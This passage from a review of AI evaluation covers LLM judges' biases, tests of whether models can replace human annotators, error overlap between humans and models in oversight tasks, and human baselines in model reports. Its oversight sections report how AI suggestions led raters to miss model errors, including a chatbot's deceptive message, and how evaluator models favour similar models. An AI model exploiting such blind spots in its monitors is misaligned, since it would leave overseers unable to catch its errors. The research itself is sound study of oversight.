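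However, each human verdict was the majority of three annotators' answers, while GPT-4 answered alone. Suppose three people each favor the same verdict on a pair and give it 87% of the time, independently and without ties. One person would then repeat a verdict 77% of the time, and the majority would do so 91% of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have been more consistent than a typical annotator. Some of the chatbots were poor at these languages, so some pairs may have been easy to judge, making both the humans and GPT-4 more consistent. Earlier studies had found that answer position affected models' verdicts more than it did here, so an evaluator's consistency has to be measured on the kind of pairs it will judge.

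### When both answers are wrong

When annotators judged that both answers contained fabrications, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, and people in 53%. Watts and colleagues examined some of the ties and found that people held answers to a higher standard, while a confident fabrication could mislead GPT-4.

Picking a winner isn't always a mistake, because one flawed answer can be better than another. The comparison also favors people somewhat. Annotators decided which answers contained fabrications, so the test left out any fabrications they missed. If the three annotators gave three different verdicts, the researchers recorded a tie, which made human ties more common. Neither problem seems likely to explain all of the 34-point gap.

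The table shows agreement measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Besides comparing pairs, the annotators and GPT-4 scored single answers for language, quality and fabrication.

| Task | Among people | GPT-4 and the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Single answers, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
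| Single answers, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 nearly matched people when judging pairs of answers but did much worse when judging single answers. Even the close results overstate its performance, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's and so easier to agree with. GPT-4 also ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher than people did, the largest rise among 11 chatbots.

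Newer AI evaluators vary in how closely they agree with people. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three human verdicts with a model's on a collection of chatbot preferences. Agreement among the three verdicts (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell to 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra and to 0.12 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### Measuring a bias relative to people

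Both GPT-4 and the annotators in the Indian study tended to prefer longer answers, and the annotators did so slightly more. Correcting a model's preference for length could therefore make its judgments less like people's.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model of this gap. It assumes that people's verdicts depend on a hidden score for how much better one answer is than the other, and that an AI evaluator's score is a distorted version of it:

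evaluator's score = β × people's score + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in creativity + …

γ is positive when the evaluator rewards a feature more than people do and negative when it rewards the feature less. The researchers couldn't observe the scores directly, so they worked out the evaluator's score from the probabilities it gave to each verdict, then looked for the values of β and γ that best explained the human verdicts.

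They applied this to 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and vote on two anonymous answers. After correction for multiple tests, three features clearly separated the six evaluators from people. For GPT-4.1, the strongest of the six, γ was −0.54 for length, −0.32 for creativity and engagement, and +0.25 for bold text. The other five evaluators differed from people in the same directions, with values as low as −2.05 for length. Each evaluator has its own scale, though, so a value further from zero doesn't necessarily mean a larger bias.

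An evaluator with a negative γ for length can still favor long answers, but less strongly than people do. Suppose two answers are equally good apart from length, and people choose the longer one 69% of the time while a model chooses it 62% of the time. A developer who completely removed the model's length bias would bring it down to 50% and widen its gap with people from 7 points to 19. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore argue for measuring a model's bias relative to people when the aim is to predict human preferences.

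If the aim is to find the more accurate answer, people's preference for longer answers is a bias that an AI evaluator should not match. The same evaluator can need to favor length more to predict people's choices, but less to judge accuracy.

The study can't show that length or bold text caused the differences, because the researchers didn't vary either one. The people and the AI evaluators also judged under different conditions, since Chatbot Arena users had asked the questions themselves, often for fun, and nobody had told the AI evaluators to value creativity. The researchers found no clear gap on technical questions, though the smaller sample made one harder to detect.

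### Checking that a rewrite changes only one thing

A matched pair can show whether length changes the verdict, but only if the longer version is otherwise as good as the original. If the rewrite introduces a mistake or makes the main point harder to find, an evaluator is right to mark it down.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check this for rewrites that lengthened an answer with explanatory or linking phrases, and for rewrites that changed its tone, for example by adding a few neutral, scholarly terms. The study's AI evaluators scored one answer at a time, but the same check would work for a probe that uses pairs.

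Six graduate students checked 250 original answers and their rewrites for each kind. Three of them compared each rewrite with its original on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, from 1 (much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better). All the averages were between 2.94 and 3.02.

An average close to 3 isn't enough, because a small or noisy study could produce one even if the rewrites did harm. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any difference larger than a margin set in advance, here 0.30 points. For the overall quality of the longer answers, the average was 2.94 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so the 90% interval is

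2.94 ± 1.645 × 0.55 / √250 = 2.88 to 3.00

The whole interval is between 2.70 and 3.30, so the rewrites passed. Some rewrites could still be bad even though the average is acceptable, and evaluators judged the longer answer worse overall in 6.3% of the ratings.

Xu and colleagues also tested adding notes that left the answer unchanged, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Notes about unhappy reviewers lowered the average score Llama 3.1 8B gave from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10. When people compared answers with and without a note about reviewers, their average rating of overall quality was 2.97, meaning they found the answers practically equivalent. The researchers conclude that the model overreacted to the notes.

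A fairer test of that conclusion would show each person only one version, as Jansen and colleagues did with essays. The people saw both versions together and could tell that only the note differed, while the model saw one version at a time. Someone who saw only the answer with the note might mark it down too.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Probes reveal particular biases, but a developer who wants to replace annotators needs a decision about the model as a whole. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It works as follows:

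1. At least three people label the same items, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and measures how well that person's labels match those of the others.
3. The researcher measures how well the model's labels match those same people.
4. The model wins if a statistical test shows that it matches them at least as well as the absent person does, minus a small margin. The usual margin is 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts.
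5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins at least half the time.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare a large set of answer pairs, and the margin is 0.10.

| Person left out | Person's agreement with the other two | Model's agreement with the same two | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72% | 74% | yes |
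| Ben | 80% | 68% | no |
| Chloe | 72% | 74% | yes |

The model wins two of the three comparisons and passes, although it is a poor substitute for Ben. Calderon, Reichart and Dror ran the test on six models and ten datasets and found that models such as GPT-4o could sometimes replace people.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Crowd workers may stop after a few items, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues later examined failed the requirements of such tests. Their own test, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't need to know whose they are. (All three inventors of the earlier test also worked on this one.)

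1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the following is positive in at least about 95% of the repeats:

alpha with the model − alpha without it + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it)

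The last term is the margin. If people's alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the alpha with the model has to stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt style, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. Some of that rise may be luck, because each model had several chances to pass. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on rating restaurant reviews, and none passed on rating how persuasive an argument was.

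Passing the test means little where people hardly agree with each other, as in some of the translation annotations. In simulations where people's alpha was below 0.05, a model that labeled at random passed between 62% and 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2. It was lower than that on all the image, video and speech preference datasets in the study.

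A pass can also hide poor agreement with a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all 123 annotators. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

### A model that repeats people's errors passes

Both tests treat agreement with people as the standard, so neither can detect an error that the model shares with them. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers. On 80 ordinary pairs, each person picks the better answer 90% of the time. On the other 20, the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident, and each person picks the worse answer 90% of the time. Model X picks answers at the same rates as a person. Model Y picks the better answer 90% of the time on all 100 pairs. Given these rates, each person's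 and each model's choices are independent of the others'.

| Respondent added to two people | Correct | Agreement with a person | Alpha of the group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third person | 74% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Model X | 74% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Model Y | 90% | 69% | 0.47 |

With enough pairs like these, model X passes both tests and the more accurate model Y fails both. Model Y's agreement with people is 13 points lower than a person's, which exceeds the 10-point margin for crowd workers, and its alpha of 0.47 is far below the 0.60 that AltRA-Test would require. A developer who relied on either test would keep model X, even though it wrongly favors long, confident answers.

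Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit but also report a reassuring simulation in which people and models shared a tendency toward one particular wrong label on each item. AltRA-Test still passed only 2% of the models that were less accurate than people and practically all of the more accurate ones. When only people had the tendency, it passed 91% of the more accurate models. But the correct label was the most likely answer on every item in that simulation. In the example above, most people are wrong on a fifth of the pairs, and this can't be detected from their labels alone.

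Researchers can find such errors by using items whose answers they know independently. Omar and colleagues did this with photographs that had established labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. For open-ended questions, researchers can plant errors, as Kim and colleagues did in translations. Swapping the order of the answers can also reveal a preference for position, even if every annotator shares it.

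Adding a second automated grader may not help much, even if its design is different. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The graders checked essays, chatbot replies and other work against lists of criteria instead of comparing pairs. The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much.

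The language models usually repeated the decision models' most confident errors, although the researchers had expected such different systems to make different mistakes. On the items that a decision model called Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would have produced. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated the errors too. Sending a decision model's least certain verdicts to a language model therefore saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with the most favorable cutoff.

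Some of these shared errors may be the annotators' mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch count a verdict as wrong when it differs from the human label, so a mistaken label would make every accurate grader look wrong in the same way. On the criteria with several levels, the automated graders agreed with one another more than with the labels. This could also happen if the annotators followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Experts could settle this by rechecking the disputed items without seeing the labels or the graders' verdicts.

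## Oversight tasks: whether people catch the errors that models miss

Oversight of AI usually means that a person or a second model checks the first model's output. The check helps only where the checker doesn't make the same mistake. Grader A in the first essay example shared both of the model's mistakes and would have caught neither.

Shared failures were a problem in software engineering long before language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and even systems with different designs tend to fail on the harder ones.

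### The same 3,957 items for people and models

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the errors of people and models overlap on tasks that resemble AI oversight. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets. On some items, people and models judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent's actions looked suspicious. On others, they judged which of two replies a user had preferred, or answered questions that tested factual knowledge, cultural knowledge and reasoning.

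The researchers recruited 416 raters online, who gave 35,613 judgments. Each item received nine judgments, three without help and three with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers used the most common answer among the three people as the human answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both much weaker than the best current models.

The table compares people without help to Sonnet.

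| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect chooser, who always picked a correct answer if either side had one, would reach

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Two respondents can have these accuracies with much more or less overlap in their errors. If the errors had been independent, both sides would have been wrong on 0.347 × 0.375 = 13.0% of items instead of 22.0%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 87.0%.

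On the items set aside for testing, correctness correlated at 0.41 between people and models and at 0.60 between the two models. This correlation is closely related to error consistency. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would get 74.9% of those items right, while doing the same with people and either model would get at least 78.1%. People were slightly less accurate than both models, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result in medicine. In a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another.

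The 12.7% is a poor guide to how often people would correct a model in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected two others because the model already got about 96% of the answers right, which left people at most about 4% to correct.

### Corrections that take no insight

A perfect chooser's score can also make a checker look more knowledgeable than it is. About half of the items in this study had only two possible answers, and on such items a coin flip is right half the time when the model is wrong. On the test items about deceptive messages, people got 46.9% right and Sonnet got 46.6%, so neither did better than guessing. A perfect chooser between them would still get 61.5%, and one between Sonnet and a coin would get about 73%. The 78.0% is therefore an upper limit, and part of the gap below it comes from lucky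 guesses that no real chooser could exploit.

Systematic differences are more useful. On robot tasks that specified the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. People were more cautious in general. With a stricter instruction, Sonnet might have caught some of the same unsafe tasks without human review.

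On the cultural questions, raters marked each of several proposed answers true or false. The format allowed more than one true answer, but nearly all the questions had exactly one. In the cases where only one side was right, people were right in 96 and Sonnet in 23 when Sonnet had marked several answers true. When Sonnet had marked one answer true, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. People may have assumed that each question had one correct answer, as in most quizzes. If so, telling Sonnet that nearly all the questions have one true answer could remove much of people's advantage.

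Some reference answers are also debatable. For items about preferred replies, raters didn't see the earlier conversation the original user had seen. When a label is wrong and both people and the model answer correctly, the item counts as a shared error, so the true overlap may be smaller than 22%.

### What happened when people had AI help

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each, but without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

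| Help | People's accuracy on all items | Where the model alone was wrong | Where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Divided task (Gemini) | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly moved because a large loss and a large gain nearly canceled out. For Sonnet's suggestions, the change was

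0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 = −0.8 points

The loss matters more for oversight, because a reviewer adds nothing by agreeing with a model that is right. When people had Sonnet's help, they were right and the model wrong on only about 7.1% of items, so always choosing the better of the two answers would give 72.4% accuracy instead of 78.0%.

In one item, for example, a chatbot gave a user an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The reference answer was that the second message was deceptive, and all three people who worked without help gave that answer. Sonnet's suggestions included that answer but also an argument that the message was truthful. Two of the three people who saw the suggestions chose "not deceptive".

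People rarely corrected Sonnet's errors, even when its suggestions included the right answer. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also suggested the correct one, raters who picked one of its suggestions chose the correct one 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on preferred replies. They didn't know which suggestion Sonnet had ranked first, so they were probably following its arguments.

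Shi and colleagues can't be certain that the help caused the losses. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the raters in each may have differed. The robot tasks, for instance, had 11 raters without help and 43 with the divided task. They also define "model wrong" by the answer the model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice a rater saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when advising people.

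Small differences in procedure nearly reversed some of the results. In an early version of the data, each factual question had about seven answers from people without help and three from people with help, which made the unassisted people look better only because more of them voted. On the cultural questions, the software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers over their formatting but almost none from people working with the divided task, which accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the help. The researchers found and corrected both problems.

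A randomized trial supports the causal interpretation. Amoei and colleagues report that physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. People in the résumé experiment similarly followed biased hiring advice.

### Why automatic choosers gained so little

A real chooser doesn't know which side is right. In the table for Sonnet, exactly one side was right on 28.2% of items, and that side was Sonnet 55% of the time. A chooser has to pick correctly on more than 55% of those items to do better than always trusting Sonnet. Picking correctly on 70% of them would raise accuracy to 69.5%, about four points higher than always trusting Sonnet.

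Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, choosing between the people's and the model's answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two. Some combinations did improve accuracy. With all test items pooled, choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people by comparing their consistency raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%, but choosing the right source every time would have raised it to 79.1%.

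The main difficulty is that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Consistency can also mislead. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The three people were also unanimous, which produced a tie, and the rule settled ties in the model's favor.

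Another rule for deciding who should answer picked Gemini for every item, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decide who should answer, using patterns from an earlier study, but this did no better than always using Gemini.

### When people are much less accurate than the model

That earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on tasks that included graduate-level science questions, long reading passages and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the 952 test items right, and people got 49.9%. On just 8.9% of items, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong.

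*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives the same breakdown for experts, comparing the majority vote of 48 senior researchers with two specially trained models on 89 pitches for management research. The remaining shares for GPT-5-mini in the table are calculated from the accuracies, assuming the 8.9% applies to the same test items.

| Comparison | Only people right | Only model right | Both right | Both wrong | Perfect chooser |
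|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online raters and Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | 49.8% | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| Online raters and GPT-5-mini | 8.9% | 27.9% | 41.0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Management experts and trained models | 14.6% | 36.0% | 27.0% | 22.5% | 77.5% |

The perfect choosers do almost equally well with the two models, but choosing correctly is harder with GPT-5-mini. On items where exactly one side was right, people were right 45% of the time with Sonnet and only 24% with GPT-5-mini, so a chooser would need much better information before overruling GPT-5-mini.

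The experts' errors overlapped with the models' about as much as independent errors would. This may reflect guessing rather than complementary insight, because the experts got only 42% of the pitches right, and respondents who often guess will make fairly independent errors even if none of them has special insight.

The best chooser that Xu and colleagues tried reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't distinguish a small benefit from none. It cites an earlier fact-checking study with a larger gain, in which people and AI together reached 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. Shi and colleagues add that people in this earlier work relied on the model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

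Xu and colleagues also showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. In both studies, help mostly benefited people when the model was right. The results differ on whether help makes people less accurate when the model is wrong, perhaps because Xu and colleagues gave it only on items where the model was unsure.

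Dividing up the task failed completely on the deception items. GPT-5-mini divided them by topic, so a conversation about gardening became a series of questions about gardening, and nobody had to consider whether the AI was being deceptive.

### Forecasts with errors in the same direction

Forecasts can be wrong by different amounts, so two forecasters can err in the same direction or in opposite ones. If two equally accurate forecasters have unbiased errors that correlate at ρ, averaging their forecasts changes the expected squared error to

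(1 + ρ) / 2 of one forecaster's error

Independent errors cut it in half, while a correlation of 0.9 leaves 95% of it.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyze a person who doesn't know exactly how good the model is. If the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, and the model's forecasts are at least somewhat related to the truth, the person can always gain by giving the model a small weight. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can count on a gain only when

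largest plausible shared error < smallest plausible signal in the model's forecast × share of noise in the person's forecast

The condition is easier to meet when the person is a poor forecaster. A good forecaster's predictions have little noise to remove, so even modest shared error can mean that a gain is not guaranteed.

Byun and Wilder measured how closely the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini correlated with human errors on two datasets. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They then tried prompts meant to make the models think differently from people. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative. The combined forecast improved slightly.

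The 0.963 correlation between human and model errors probably exaggerates how alike people and models think. A forecast's error is the gap between the probability and what happened, and both forecasters face the same outcome. Suppose one always forecasts 45% and the other always forecasts 55%. Both are too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither forecast contains any information. The reported squared error of the human forecasts, 0.514, is also odd, because always forecasting 50% would give 0.25 on an ordinary probability scale.

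*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three older models correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions. It compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research with different questions, so the same caution applies.

### Whether a second model can do the checking

A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer, but two studies from 2025 found that it may be less independent of the first than it seems, even if it comes from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong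 answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

The 33% is easy to exceed because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who missed a question might also favor the same one. The leaderboard data include no human answers, so they don't show whether models share more errors than people do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They extended error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability a model gives to each option. They also found that AI evaluators favored models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of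 the questions (51% against 41%).

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five weaker open models. Together, the three provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models, by the effective-sample-size formula from the court experiments. Adding eight other models, including the five weaker ones, raised this to 3.8 but made the majority vote slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%), so more independent opinions help little if they are often wrong.

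Wrong labels could explain much of the correlation among strong models, as they could for the automated graders that repeated one another's errors. If two models each pick the truly better answer 96% of the time, independently, and 4% of the labels are wrong, both will appear to be 92% accurate and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their weaker models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on it.

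Models' findings also overlap less when the task is to find errors in a long text. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase if the systems' findings were pooled. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

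People may catch errors that additional models would miss. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. This doesn't show that they caught different errors, because reviewers can also differ in which minor points they mention.

### An audit of clinicians and models

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure the overlap on their own cases before adopting a model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, the hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and both answers would go against a reference standard. The proposal includes no data of its own, but gives an example with 1,000 cases:

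| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only the clinician wrong | 8.0% |
| Only the model wrong | 6.0% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The actual rate is 2.1 times as high. The paper suggests that a hospital might reject any model for which this ratio is above 1.2.

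Such a strict limit would be hard to apply. The audit counts as inconclusive if the margin of error includes the limit, and Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. The ratio can also rule out a useful model. In the example, a perfect chooser would reduce the error rate from 9.5% to 1.5%, even though the errors overlap more than chance would predict. The share of errors that clinicians correct when they use the model would be a better basis for the decision, and Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model.

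The advice to keep the clinician's and the model's diagnoses separate has better support. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Clinicians and models are each a weaker check on the other once they have seen the other's opinion.

When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician who hasn't seen either answer. In the example, the second clinician would review at least 140 of the 1,000 cases. The review would miss any of the 15 shared errors in which the first clinician and the model made the same wrong diagnosis, because those cases wouldn't be sent for review.

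## Human baselines in published AI evaluations

Any claim that a model does better than people depends on who those people were, how researchers recruited and paid them, how much time they had, what tools they could use and how many attempts they were allowed. It also depends on how their results are used as a baseline. A hospital could compare a model with one clinician, the average clinician or a panel, and the model might do better than one of these baselines and worse than another.

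Published human baselines often omit details about the participants. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses 401 questions on arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects that 189 residents of the US and UK had answered. The participants were aged 19 to 78, but the data contain nothing about them as individuals. A researcher therefore can't check whether a model that beats the group's average would also beat any science graduates in the group.

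The choice of participants matters even for puzzles that seem to need no special knowledge. One grid puzzle in *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies, illustrates Kepler's law that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Participants can solve it by noticing that a purple area stays the same size, but anyone who remembers the law has an advantage. *ARCANA* warns that human accuracy may therefore differ between populations.

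### Averages and majority votes

Suppose each person gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right when all three people are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same people can therefore supply very different scores for a model to beat.

| How the researcher combines the answers | Human score |
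|---|---|
| Average of individuals | 70% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% |
| Correct if any of three people is correct | 97.3% |

A model that scores 80% can beat the average person and a majority vote of three people, but lose to a majority vote of five. Voting helps less when people make the same mistakes, and it hurts when most of them are wrong. If three people each had an independent 40% chance of being right, their majority vote would be right 35.2% of the time.

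A "pooled" human score can mean the average accuracy of individual annotators or the accuracy of their majority vote. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, five annotators each answered the same 300 questions. Their "pooled" accuracy of 85.27% is an average, the share of all 1,500 answers that were correct. A majority vote would have scored about 97% if their mistakes were independent, and about 85% if they all missed the same questions. A model at 90% would beat the average annotator but might lose to the vote. In Shi and colleagues' oversight study, the human score came from a vote among three people.

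### What developers should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, the documents developers publish about how they tested new models. The standard covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Scores reflect only the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely.

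Five of its items concern human baselines. The developer has to put this information in the model report even if another organization tested the people.

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number of people and their qualifications, including the field and the education or experience of any experts | How the developer recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
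| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics | Margins of error, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the model's test |
| Test conditions | Time allowed and resources available, such as internet access | How the developer motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
| If there is no baseline, the reason | A brief explanation | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
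| If there is no baseline, the alternative | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why that comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the items with an invented evaluation. Fifteen experts with PhDs have eight hours and internet access but no AI tools. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. They average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The invented model averages 47.3% over five runs under standard conditions. It scores 63.7% with extra supporting software, higher limits on computation and the best of five attempts counted.

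A developer could therefore accurately describe the same model as either well below the experts or slightly above them. The 63.7% is still useful in safety testing, because someone planning an attack can also try five times. But it measures performance with several chances, which the experts' average does not.

A weak human baseline makes a model look more capable than it is. This helps a developer advertise the model, but in a test of dangerous knowledge it overstates the danger. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to give human participants enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try. An unusually strong human panel could make a dangerous model look harmless.

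A developer may skip the human baseline if it would be infeasible or uninformative. Testing people might be too expensive or illegal, or earlier models might already score far above experts. The developer then has to offer another reference point. For a model that isn't among the most capable, a comparison with a stronger model is enough. Otherwise, a panel of experts can decide in advance which scores would be worrying.

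### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. For 16 of 23 items, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. No report met the minimum for any of the other seven.

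Coverage of any single test was much lower. OpenAI's report met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores for it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, although it was the only company to give labeled margins of error for this test.

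Reed and colleagues then added expert scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The original chart showed that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts.

For the virology test, however, Reed and colleagues disclose a flaw in the added comparison. The experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one, which is much easier. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version. When the test's developer, SecureBio, gave them the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The question sets also differed slightly, so the change of format may not explain the whole drop, but a drop of 15 points or more is large enough to decide whether a model appears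 to beat experts.

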